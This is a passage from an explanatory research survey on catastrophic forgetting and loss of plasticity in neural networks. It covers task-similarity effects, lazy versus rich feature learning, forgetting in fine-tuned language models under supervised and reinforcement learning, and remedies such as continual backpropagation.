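Transfer is how much learning only the first task reduces error on the second. Retention is the reduction in error on the first task that remains after learning both. On either measure, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than an untrained network, and a negative score is worse.

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Transfer | Retention |
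|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is a second task that needs new answers to familiar inputs. On the second task, an untrained network outputs zero and has an error of 1, while a network trained on the first task gives confident but unrelated answers and has an error of 2. Increasing feature similarity improves transfer only until it equals the readout similarity, and transfer becomes negative once feature similarity is more than twice the readout similarity. Masip and colleagues analyzed individual features and also found that the worst case is shared features with conflicting uses.

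Some of this damage is unavoidable in Hiratani's model because the tasks share one weight matrix. If the features are identical and the readouts differ, no setting of the weights solves both tasks. Lee, Goldt and Saxe's student networks had a separate head for each task, which removes that conflict. However, *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) agrees with Hiratani. Its student network followed a gradually changing teacher and forgot more when only the teacher's output layer changed than when only its input or hidden layers did.

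### Where the middle is not the worst

In Hiratani's formula, forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only under narrow conditions. If the readouts are identical, forgetting follows the curve that Goldfarb and colleagues found for extreme overparameterization, which peaks in the middle. Setting the slope of the general formula to zero shows that a middle peak exists only when the readout similarity is above about 0.94, and that it is the highest point of the curve only above about 0.96. Below about 0.96, forgetting is worst when the features are identical. Forgetting at the middle peak is also small, at most about 0.07, compared with 2 for identical features and unrelated readouts.

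Hiratani tested how well these results carry over to a nonlinear network by training one with a hidden layer on handwritten digits. Each digit had a four-number code, and the target was a random projection of that code. Shuffling some of the pixels changed the features, and altering the projection changed the readout. The extreme cases matched the formula's predictions, including negative transfer and retention when the pixels stayed the same and the targets changed. A peak also appeared at intermediate feature similarity when the readouts were nearly identical, but it disappeared after longer training. Hiratani concludes that benchmarks such as permuted MNIST involve a fairly harmless kind of task change.

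Forgetting can also rise steadily as tasks become less alike. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned a first task, then four others, then a final task that shared some of its classes with the first. The network forgot more when the first and final tasks shared fewer classes. The conflict with results that show a peak in forgetting is smaller than it appears, because a final task with some of the old classes also retrains the network on them. The paper's theory gives an upper bound on forgetting that can only grow with the gap between tasks, so it could not have predicted a peak. In the experiments, forgetting was also lower when similar tasks came close together in the sequence.

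### How far the features move

Real networks can behave like the linear models or the teacher-student models, depending on their setup. In the lazy regime, a network's features stay close to their random starting values, while in the rich regime they change substantially during training.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) used a single setting, γ₀, to vary how much a network learns its features. They divided the network's output by a factor proportional to γ₀ and adjusted the learning rate to match, so the units have to change more to produce the same output when γ₀ is larger. The network is lazy when γ₀ is close to 0 and rich when it is 1.

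In ordinary training on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning always helped. On Split CIFAR-10, learned in stages, forgetting stayed low as γ₀ increased and then rose sharply past a threshold. The representations of old inputs, compared using CKA, began to change at about the same point. Final accuracy was best at a γ₀ of about 0.1, where the network learned each new task much better than a fully lazy one but had not yet begun to forget much. The best value was the same for narrow and wide networks, so researchers could find it cheaply on a small network. (The sharpness of the threshold may be partly an artifact. The learning rate grew with the square of γ₀, and Graldi and colleagues suspect that it was too high at the rich end.)

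They also derived the rate of forgetting for two tasks, which holds for any amount of feature learning:

d(forgetting)/dt = −Σ Δ(old) · K(old, new) · Δ(new)

The sum runs over pairs of old and new examples, Δ is the target minus the output, and K is the overlap between the two examples in the neural tangent kernel. In a lazy network K is fixed, and the formula describes the linear models. In a rich network K changes along with the features, so training on the new task can change how much the tasks overlap. An overlap measured before the second task may therefore be an unreliable predictor of forgetting in a rich network.

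Graldi and colleagues use the same idea to explain a disagreement over whether wider networks forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting barely changed when they varied the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten. Later, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues found that width helped, and Jonathan Wenger and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared with longer training. In networks set up the usual way, extra width makes training lazier, and long training makes it richer again. When Graldi and colleagues held feature learning at the rich end, extra width no longer reduced forgetting.

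Greater task similarity, measured as the share of pixels that stayed in place between versions of MNIST, reduced the change in features and raised the γ₀ threshold above which forgetting set in. The trend was steady, unlike the peak that Goldfarb and colleagues found with a similar benchmark.

For very similar tasks, rich training can reduce forgetting. When Graldi and colleagues split 200 classes of small photographs into five tasks of 40, forgetting first rose and then fell as γ₀ increased. At high γ₀, the features changed a lot during the first task and little after that, presumably because they already suited the later tasks. With tasks of two classes each, the features kept changing throughout.

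A rich network can also protect what it has learned by separating its representations of different tasks. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich networks represented dissimilar tasks at right angles and re-used the same directions for similar ones. Both outcomes are good, and they are roughly what the re-use account predicts for very dissimilar and very similar tasks.

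### Tests on robots and graphs

Experiments with robots support the claim that similar inputs with different answers can cause forgetting. In *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained robot control networks to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks in sequence, all with the same tabletop scene and objects, and replayed some old data throughout. Across three task orders, two of the ten tasks accounted for more than half of all the forgetting. In 80 cases where the network learned one task after another, the success rate on the old task fell by 20% on average in the worst five and rose by 0.1% in the other 75.

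In one of the worst cases, a robot learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and then learned to put the bowl on a plate. After learning the second task, it reached for the bowl when it should have picked up the cheese. The network's representations of the two tasks overlapped, probably because the objects were close together and both instructions contained the word "bowl".

To test this explanation, Du and colleagues looked for moments in the new demonstrations where the network's representation was close to that of old data but its predicted action was far from the correct one. They then selected the old examples most similar to those moments. When they excluded the top 10% of these examples from the data available for replay, forgetting rose more than 4.5-fold. Reserving a tenth of a small replay store for such examples cut forgetting on the most conflicting pairs by 63%.

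This is fairly strong evidence that a small region of conflict causes most of the forgetting, but weaker evidence on whether the difference in actions matters as much as the overlap in inputs. On the ten tasks with the same scene, choosing old examples by overlap alone reduced average forgetting, measured as the drop in success rate, from 0.18 to 0.13. Considering the actions as well reduced it to about 0.11, a small further gain given standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

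The same kind of conflict appeared when a real robot learned to open three jars of the same shape. One lid turned counterclockwise, another turned clockwise, and the third lifted straight off. Without replay, the robot forgot the earlier jars almost completely. The first two jars conflicted during the final approach to the lid, where the camera images were nearly the same but one jar required moving right and the other moving left. None of these experiments varied similarity over a range, so they can't show whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity.

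Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis released publicly in 2026, varied task similarity. A program learned the shortest route across a small graph of connected points, trained on an altered version of the graph, then returned to the original. Across 100 trials at each of three graph sizes, Graham found no statistically significant effect of similarity on forgetting. At the two smaller sizes, average forgetting looked highest for the most similar and the most different graphs, which would be the opposite of a peak at intermediate similarity.

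This is a weak test of the rule. The results were very noisy, with few graphs at the extremes, and Graham counted any change in the length of the route as forgetting, even if the route got shorter. More importantly, the program had no neural network. It kept a table with a separate value for each move from each point, so there were no shared features through which one task could interfere with the other. Graham suggests repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a network. That would come much closer to testing the rule.

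## Pretrained networks and language models

Most of the networks described so far began with random weights and learned a few small tasks. Networks in everyday use are far larger, and they train on a huge, varied collection of images or text before learning a specific task. Either difference might ease the dilemma, since a larger network has more weights to spare and a broadly trained one may need to change less to learn a new task.

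### Width

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, trained two-layer networks on five tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. Networks with 32 neurons per layer lost an average of 36.9 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, and those with 2,048 lost 26.7. The wide networks also learned each new task slightly better, so they did not forget less simply because they learned less. On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, an image network eight times as wide as the original lost 29.4 points instead of 37.3. Extra depth had no effect or made forgetting worse.

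More capacity can't be the whole reason larger networks forget less. One linear layer and two stacked linear layers can compute the same functions, yet Mirzadeh and colleagues constructed a pair of tasks on which the first forgets nothing and the second can forget. They point instead to training, because the gradients of different tasks were closer to right angles in wider networks, so a step on the new task interfered less with the old one.

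The benefit of widening a network levels off. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, repeated the rotation experiment with up to 65,536 neurons in one hidden layer, using small images of digits and clothing.

| Hidden neurons | Forgetting, digits (points) | Forgetting, clothing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 37.7 | 46.0 |
| 2,048 | 31.2 | 44.8 |
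| 32,768 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| 65,536 | 26.7 | 44.6 |

Guha and Lakshman also proved an upper bound on how much old outputs change. The bound shrinks in proportion to W^(−β), where W is the width and β depends on the data. They estimated β at 0.31 for the digits and 0.12 for the clothing. At 0.12, halving the bound requires a network roughly 320 times as wide. The proof assumes that weights move less in wider networks, which they observed but did not derive. On photographs of house numbers, forgetting rose with width in networks of two and three layers. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that weights changed a lot during training even at widths beyond practical use, which may explain why the theory of very wide networks is little help here.

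### Size with pretraining

Size helps much more when the network is pretrained. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained image networks on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million photographs in about 26,000 classes, and then taught them Split CIFAR-10 as two tasks of five classes. A vision transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a point. In their earlier experiments, a ResNet-18 without pretraining had lost close to 40.

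Pretrained networks also start out better at the first task, which could have explained why they forget less. The researchers therefore stopped training the pretrained ResNets on the first task early, so that they scored no higher than ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones forgot least, while size made no clear difference to those trained from scratch. Pretraining may reduce forgetting partly by spreading the classes out. The average overlap between classes from the two tasks, where 0 means their representations are at right angles, was 0.47 in a pretrained ResNet-101 and 0.91 in one trained from scratch.

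The networks retained what they had learned during pretraining less well than these later tasks. The table gives their accuracy on ImageNet-21k, the pretraining dataset, before and after fine-tuning on one of two small datasets.

| Network | After pretraining | Then CIFAR-10 | Then house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 5.7 million weights | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, 86.7 million weights | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
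| ResNet, 62.6 million weights | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

The larger transformer held on to much more, but the large ResNet lost almost everything after learning ten digits. Without a probe on the old classes, we can't tell how much of this is readout misalignment. It is the more relevant result for language models, because the abilities people want to keep there come mostly from pretraining. (The same paper includes a preliminary test on language models of 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, which learned movie reviews and then Wikipedia. The larger ones did better on the two together.)

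### What fine-tuned language models lose

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model to make it more useful, usually starting with instruction tuning, which trains it to answer requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

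Average accuracy is a poor way to find out what fine-tuning costs. A model that forgets one president and learns another scores the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question, and counted as forgotten every question that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it. On multiple-choice tests some of these are lucky guesses that ran out of luck, so they subtract the number expected by chance:

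(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracies before and after and k is the number of options. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, luck accounts for 2 points of the forgetting.

In a comparison of nearly 30 pairs of models, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama families, on 12 benchmarks, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in math. Training base models to reason at length gave larger gains with about the same forgetting. Continued pretraining on code or math caused low to moderate losses in all categories. Larger models generally forgot somewhat less.

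This is milder than most earlier papers reported. Those papers often trained a model on one narrow task after another, while developers usually mix many kinds of data. The breadth of the mixture seems to matter, since the OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, forgot a low to moderate amount, but the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, forgot a lot. Careless fine-tuning can still be destructive. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting from standard LoRA fine-tuning in models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights.

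Harmon and colleagues' counts are also noisy because they sampled answers with some randomness, so a model tested twice would get some questions right one time and wrong the next. Their correction removes this noise only if a model either always answers a question correctly or guesses evenly among the options, but real models also favor some options without always choosing them.

### Suppressed or erased

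Some of these losses don't look like lost knowledge. When asked who was president, a model trained further on code might put the name inside a block of code, where the scoring program couldn't find it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. OpenCodeReasoner models sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of a letter. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure counts such failures as forgetting, and that some of the gains from instruction tuning probably come from the model expressing old knowledge more easily.

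They also cite a 2024 study by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, who concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it has been given and does not erase its abilities. Another study they cite traced most of the decline in performance after fine-tuning to a weaker ability to follow instructions. An ability lost in this way is suppressed, much as in readout misalignment, except that the fault need not lie in the last layer.

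The best evidence against a simple version of this account comes from a language model's readout, which has one row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion weights during further training. Across five settings, they found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. This may be the class-incremental problem again, with the rare tokens in place of the old classes.

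Repairing those readout rows after training recovered less than 5% of the lost ability, which suggests that the rows had not merely drifted. Protecting them during training prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable setups of up to 12 billion weights. The failure of the later repair is surprising, because resetting the top layers of an image network recovered much of its lost accuracy in the 2020 experiments. Perhaps the language models' lower layers had adjusted to the altered rows. Whatever the cause, damage that begins in the readout isn't necessarily easy to undo by repairing the readout.

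Failing to restore an ability, with a prompt or by other means, doesn't prove that fine-tuning erased it, because a different method might have worked. A prompt that does restore the ability is strong evidence that it survived. Recovery after brief retraining is weaker evidence, because the retraining may have taught the skill anew. As with a linear probe, the result needs to be compared with that of a model that never had the skill. If copying activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one restores the ability, the later layers can still use the old signal, but the fine-tuned model may no longer be able to produce it.

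### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

How a model is trained on a new task affects how much it forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the tasks they hadn't trained on, along with math and safety. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with no noticeable drop on the others, while supervised fine-tuning caused clear drops. A lower learning rate made the drops smaller, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

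Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same gap in Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained dozens of versions by each method on math, science questions or tool use, which let them compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods, and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

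KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y)/π(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y. π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after fine-tuning. They averaged the sum over inputs from the new task, so calculating it requires no data from old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small experiment to show why the two methods differ. They trained a network to recognize clothing. It also learned to answer an even digit with any even digit, and an odd digit with any odd digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

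Suppose a network shown an image of a 4 gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. Reinforcement learning that rewards every even answer can raise all five even digits to 0.198. The network is then right 99% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.14. Supervised training on data that label every even image "0" might instead raise 0 to 0.95 and lower the other even digits to 0.01 each. That network is also right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 2.0.

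Across many such runs, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on how much the activations changed accounted for 52% to 55%, and those based on how much the weights changed accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

A third factor could explain this correlation, but the researchers also manipulated the KL divergence. They trained the small network on correct labels chosen to keep the divergence as low as possible, and supervised training then caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which answers the model trains on, and its own current answers (on-policy data) are close to what it already does. Chen and colleagues similarly found that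 supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass, though answers written once by the original model weren't enough.

Training on correct answers can still harm performance on earlier tasks, because the model also learns the style of those answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that fitting the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Idealized reinforcement learning avoids this shift by treating all correct answers alike.

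Reinforcement learning does not always cause less forgetting than supervised training. Chen and colleagues built a toy case in which it caused slightly more, using a model that could represent only a single cluster of answers. Harmon and colleagues saw so little difference between the two methods that they reported them together. The released models they compared differed in training data as well as method, so their comparison is a weaker test of the method itself, though it may better reflect what users get. The controlled comparisons may also overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* took its math answers for supervised training from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model that reasons at length, and few developers would expect a 3-billion-weight model to learn that style without losing some of its other abilities.

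There is also no agreed explanation of why a large shift in a model's answers to new questions should make its answers to old ones worse. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't know whether the relation holds in the largest models. In their tests, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights started from different levels of general ability, but all three lost old abilities when supervised fine-tuning brought them to high scores on the science questions.

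### Can pretraining go on too long?

In the 2022 image experiments, more pretraining always reduced forgetting, but this may not hold for language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights. The base model improved steadily with more pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on following instructions, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did no better than the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

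The proposed cause is growing fragility. When Springer and colleagues added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, the damage rose with the length of pretraining. They explain this with a linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives the noise one more thing to disturb, and the loss of the disturbed network changes by at least

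(2dγ² − σ) · σ

where d is the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 1, a feature of strength 0.5 improves the undisturbed network by 0.25 but makes the disturbed one worse by at least 0.25. Later features are weaker, so there comes a point where each one costs more than it brings.

The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model had seen about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. These experiments can't show whether this ratio determines when the effect appears. If it does, Llama-3-8B, at about 1,900 tokens per weight, is not far from the range where the effect began.

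*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes catastrophic overtraining to the learning rate. It argues from sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where sharpness is below about 2/η, because above that each step lands farther from the minimum than it started. Developers lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, which lets the model settle in sharper regions, where a fine-tuning step of the same size does more harm.

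If this account is right, the remedy is a different learning-rate schedule rather than less data. Springer and colleagues' design gives it some support, because the public checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so longer pretraining also meant a lower rate. To separate the two, they trained small models that all finished at a learning rate of zero, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. Longer runs spend more steps at low rates, so sharpening might explain that result too. Measuring the sharpness of the small models would help test this.

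Other work supports the effect but suggests it may be avoidable. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make OLMo's fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances, whereas it made small image networks less sensitive. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* reduced the harm in OLMo-1B by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss, or by replaying some pretraining text throughout. *EvoLM* (2025) contrasts the finding with earlier evidence that heavily pretrained models keep improving reliably, but notes that the earlier work did not settle what happens after further training.

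### How far the representations move

Crosscoders have followed individual features through pretraining, as described earlier. For the step from base model to instruction-tuned model, Rofin and colleagues used a simpler measure on four models of a billion weights each: two versions of OLMo, Hubble and Gemma 3. In each layer they found the directions in which the activations vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the principal angles between the two sets. (They tried CKA as well and found it too noisy.)

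The angle grew fastest in the first steps and then more slowly. At the same training loss, it was larger for models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate, and those models also did worse on six tests of general ability. The angle was larger because the benefit of a step levels off as the step gets bigger, while the drift does not. If a full step lowers the loss by 5 and a half step lowers it by 3.75, the half step gives three-quarters of the improvement with half the drift. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less drift.

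Drift also depends on whether a model is trained with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues took models that had learned the new task equally well and compared their representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, using a variant of CKA that considers only each input's nearest neighbors. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The models that drifted further also forgot more, but drift isn't a good gauge of forgetting, because in the small digit experiment the same amount of change in activations went with different amounts of forgetting depending on the training method.

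Neither score shows whether a linear probe trained on the base model would still detect the same concept after fine-tuning. A rotation of the activations can make an old probe useless, but the principal angles stay at zero if the rotation is within the same subspace, and the CKA variant ignores rotation. In Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, most of the shared features kept their direction, so a probe for one of those would probably still work. A direct test would compare the old probe with a newly trained one on each later checkpoint, as researchers do with the readouts of image networks.

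## Losing the ability to learn

A network trained on one task after another can forget old tasks, and it can also become worse at learning new ones. Eventually it may do worse on a new task than a network of the same design with fresh random weights. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Psychologists noticed it in small networks around 2000, but most of the work on it is from the 2020s.

Forgetting can occur without any loss of plasticity, though the two are easy to confuse. Reinitializing a network's weights before every task would erase everything it had learned but leave its ability to learn new tasks intact.

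Researchers measure it in two ways. They can score the network on each new task as it arrives, which works if all the tasks are equally hard. Or they can pause training, copy the network, train the copy on a separate probe task and then throw the copy away. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, used the second method and defined the plasticity of a checkpoint with weights θ as

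P(θ) = b − average final loss on the probe tasks

where b is a fixed baseline. Loss of plasticity is the change in P since the start of training, so b cancels out. If a fresh network gets the probe loss down to 0.1 in 2,000 steps and a later checkpoint only gets it down to 0.4, the change is −0.3. (Intransigence, from the start of this report, uses a different yardstick, a network trained on all the tasks together.)

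Just after a switch to a new task, a network still gives confident answers suited to the last one, so its loss may be much higher than a fresh network's. By this definition, it has lost no ability to learn if it catches up within the allotted steps. The result therefore depends a good deal on the number of steps. Lyle and colleagues found that the loss of networks already trained on earlier tasks fell more slowly than before but did not get stuck at a higher level, so a longer test might have shown a smaller gap.

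### Thousands of small tasks

The best-known evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet into a long series of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. A thousand classes give about half a million such pairs. For each pair, they trained a small image network on 1,200 images for 250 passes and tested it on 200 others. They reset the network's head each time the pair changed.

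The network reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it performed about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. The learning rate affected when the decline began, and some networks improved at first, but accuracy eventually fell at every learning rate tested.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on five CIFAR-100 classes, then added five more at a time until it had all 100. Accuracy falls as the number of possible answers grows, so at each stage they compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was ahead at first because its earlier training helped. It began to fall behind after 40 classes, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's. Forgetting can't explain this gap, because the network kept training on the old classes.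 The loss was much smaller than in the first experiment, but the network and its training were closer to ordinary practice.

The effect was worst in reinforcement learning. A program learned to make a simulated four-legged robot walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It used PPO, a standard algorithm that developers also use to train language models. The program did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Performance collapsed even when the friction stayed constant. It rose for about 3 million steps, which is where such experiments usually stop, but by 20 million steps the robot was failing every time. The training data still changed in this case because the program's behavior affects the data it learns from.

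Dohare and colleagues attribute that collapse to a lack of both stability and plasticity, since the program forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn it. The optimizer, Adam, also contributed. It divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. At the usual settings the estimate updates much more slowly than the average, so a sudden large gradient produces a very large step. Lyle and colleagues had seen such steps kill most of a network's units when they reshuffled the labels of handwritten digits. Better Adam settings made the robot's decline less severe but did not stop it.

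Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that other reinforcement-learning programs also lost the ability to learn good ways of playing as they cycled through a series of Atari games.

### Resetting a few units at a time

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with one extra step. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how useful each hidden unit is:

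u ← η · u + (1 − η) · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current activation, the sum runs over its outgoing weights w, and the decay rate η is 0.99. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. At each step the algorithm selects the lowest-scoring units, a tiny share of the total, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A new unit therefore adds nothing to the output until training changes its outgoing weights. Because it also starts with a score of zero, the algorithm doesn't replace it for a set number of updates. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

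This removed the whole deficit on CIFAR-100 and kept the two-way classifier learning for 5,000 tasks. On the last task, the classifier reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, while a fresh network needed about 125. The classifier ended up only slightly more accurate than the fresh network. The robot also needed a light penalty on large weights.

Two older methods also helped. L2 regularization, a form of weight decay, keeps the weights small. Shrink-and-perturb does the same and also adds a little random noise to every weight. Both helped only in a fairly narrow range of settings and could do harm outside it.

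### Four signs of wear

A newly initialized network and one that has lost some of its ability to learn differ only in their weights, so some property of the weights must explain the loss. Researchers have mostly looked at four symptoms.

A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, its gradient is also zero and its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues called a unit dead if it output zero for all of 2,000 sample images. They trained networks on up to 800 versions of permuted MNIST, and at one learning rate up to a quarter of the units died. For smoother kinds of unit, researchers divide a unit's average activation by the average for its layer and call the unit dormant if the ratio is below a small threshold, such as 0.01.

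**Falling effective rank.** This measures how many directions a layer's activations really use. Take the singular values of the table of activations, divide each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 9 and 1 give about 1.4, because the second direction contributes little. A low effective rank may be enough for the current task but leaves few directions for the next task to use.

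Researchers usually measure weight growth by the average absolute value of the weights. Networks with large weights tend to have a more sharply curved loss. In networks that normalize their activations, an update of a given size also changes the output less when the weights are large.

**A badly conditioned loss.** The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along different directions in weight space. The condition number is the largest divided by the smallest. Suppose the sharpest direction has a curvature of 90. By the stability limit from the last section, the learning rate must then stay below about 2/90, or 0.022. In a linear model, K steps at learning rate η multiply the error along a direction of curvature λ by

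(1 − ηλ)^K

At a learning rate of 0.02, a thousand steps remove essentially all the error along a direction with a curvature of 1, but leave 82% of it along a direction with a curvature of 0.01. A network with many such flat directions will learn any task slowly unless the errors lie along other directions.

### Which of them are causes?

Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained 128 reinforcement-learning agents on toy problems made from image collections. They measured the agents' plasticity along with four symptoms of its loss, which were the number of inactive units, the rank of the features, the rank of the weights and the size of the weights. A higher value of each was associated with more plasticity on some problems and less on others, so they concluded that none of the four could be the cause of plasticity loss.

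*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) adds counterexamples to the idea that weight growth or a drop in representation rank explains the loss of plasticity. In a ReLU network, plasticity kept falling after the weights stopped growing. A network without any nonlinearity kept its plasticity even though its weights grew seemingly without limit. In a tanh network, the rank of the representation dropped early on, but the error did not change.

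These results rule out a single cause of plasticity loss in all networks, but a factor such as weight growth could still do damage in one network and be outweighed by other factors in another. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) came to this view in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They point out that a network whose units have all died gets no gradient, so its weights stop growing. The networks that have lost the most plasticity can therefore have smaller weights than healthier ones, even if weight growth is harmful.

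Researchers have also deliberately reduced networks' ability to learn. In one experiment, they trained networks to output random numbers with a large constant added, and then to output a new set of numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the new set. The harm came from the network devoting one dominant direction of its features to the constant, and it required no change of task during the first stage. In another experiment, they repeatedly reshuffled image labels, either all at once or a small fraction at a time, keeping the total amount of reshuffling the same. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did very little harm, and larger fractions did more.

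Abrupt task switches seem to hurt because the first updates push a unit's inputs up or down for every example together. Some units then die. Others end up with inputs that are always positive, which Lyle and colleagues call zombie units. A ReLU unit in that state passes its input along unchanged, so it adds nothing that a linear layer couldn't do. Replacing ReLU with a version that never outputs a flat zero prevents the deaths but not the zombies. Combining layer normalization, which rescales each layer's inputs to a standard range, with L2 regularization protected plasticity in all of Lyle and colleagues' classification tests, and accuracy tended to rise over 20 tasks.

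Dohare and colleagues' comparison of remedies weakens the case for effective rank in particular. Networks trained with shrink-and-perturb had a lower effective rank than those with plain training, yet kept nearly all their plasticity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, left all three tracked symptoms at about the same level as plain training but made the loss of plasticity worse.

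The strongest recent case for a single underlying cause points to the curvature of the loss. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) found that before a network fails on new tasks, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues at the start of each task shrink to almost nothing. On the two-way ImageNet tasks, networks that started a task with more usable directions finished it with higher accuracy. The paper also proves that shuffling the pixels of the digits leaves the geometry of learning unchanged in very wide linearized networks. The new versions of permuted MNIST are then no harder than the first, so the difficulty must come from what earlier training did to the network.

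They tested seven ways of training on four problems:

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Two-way ImageNet | Growing CIFAR-100 | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Penalty for low effective rank | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| L2 regularization | kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Continual backpropagation | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Layer normalization and L2 | lost | kept | kept | kept |
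| Spectral regularization | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Penalty for low effective rank and L2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |

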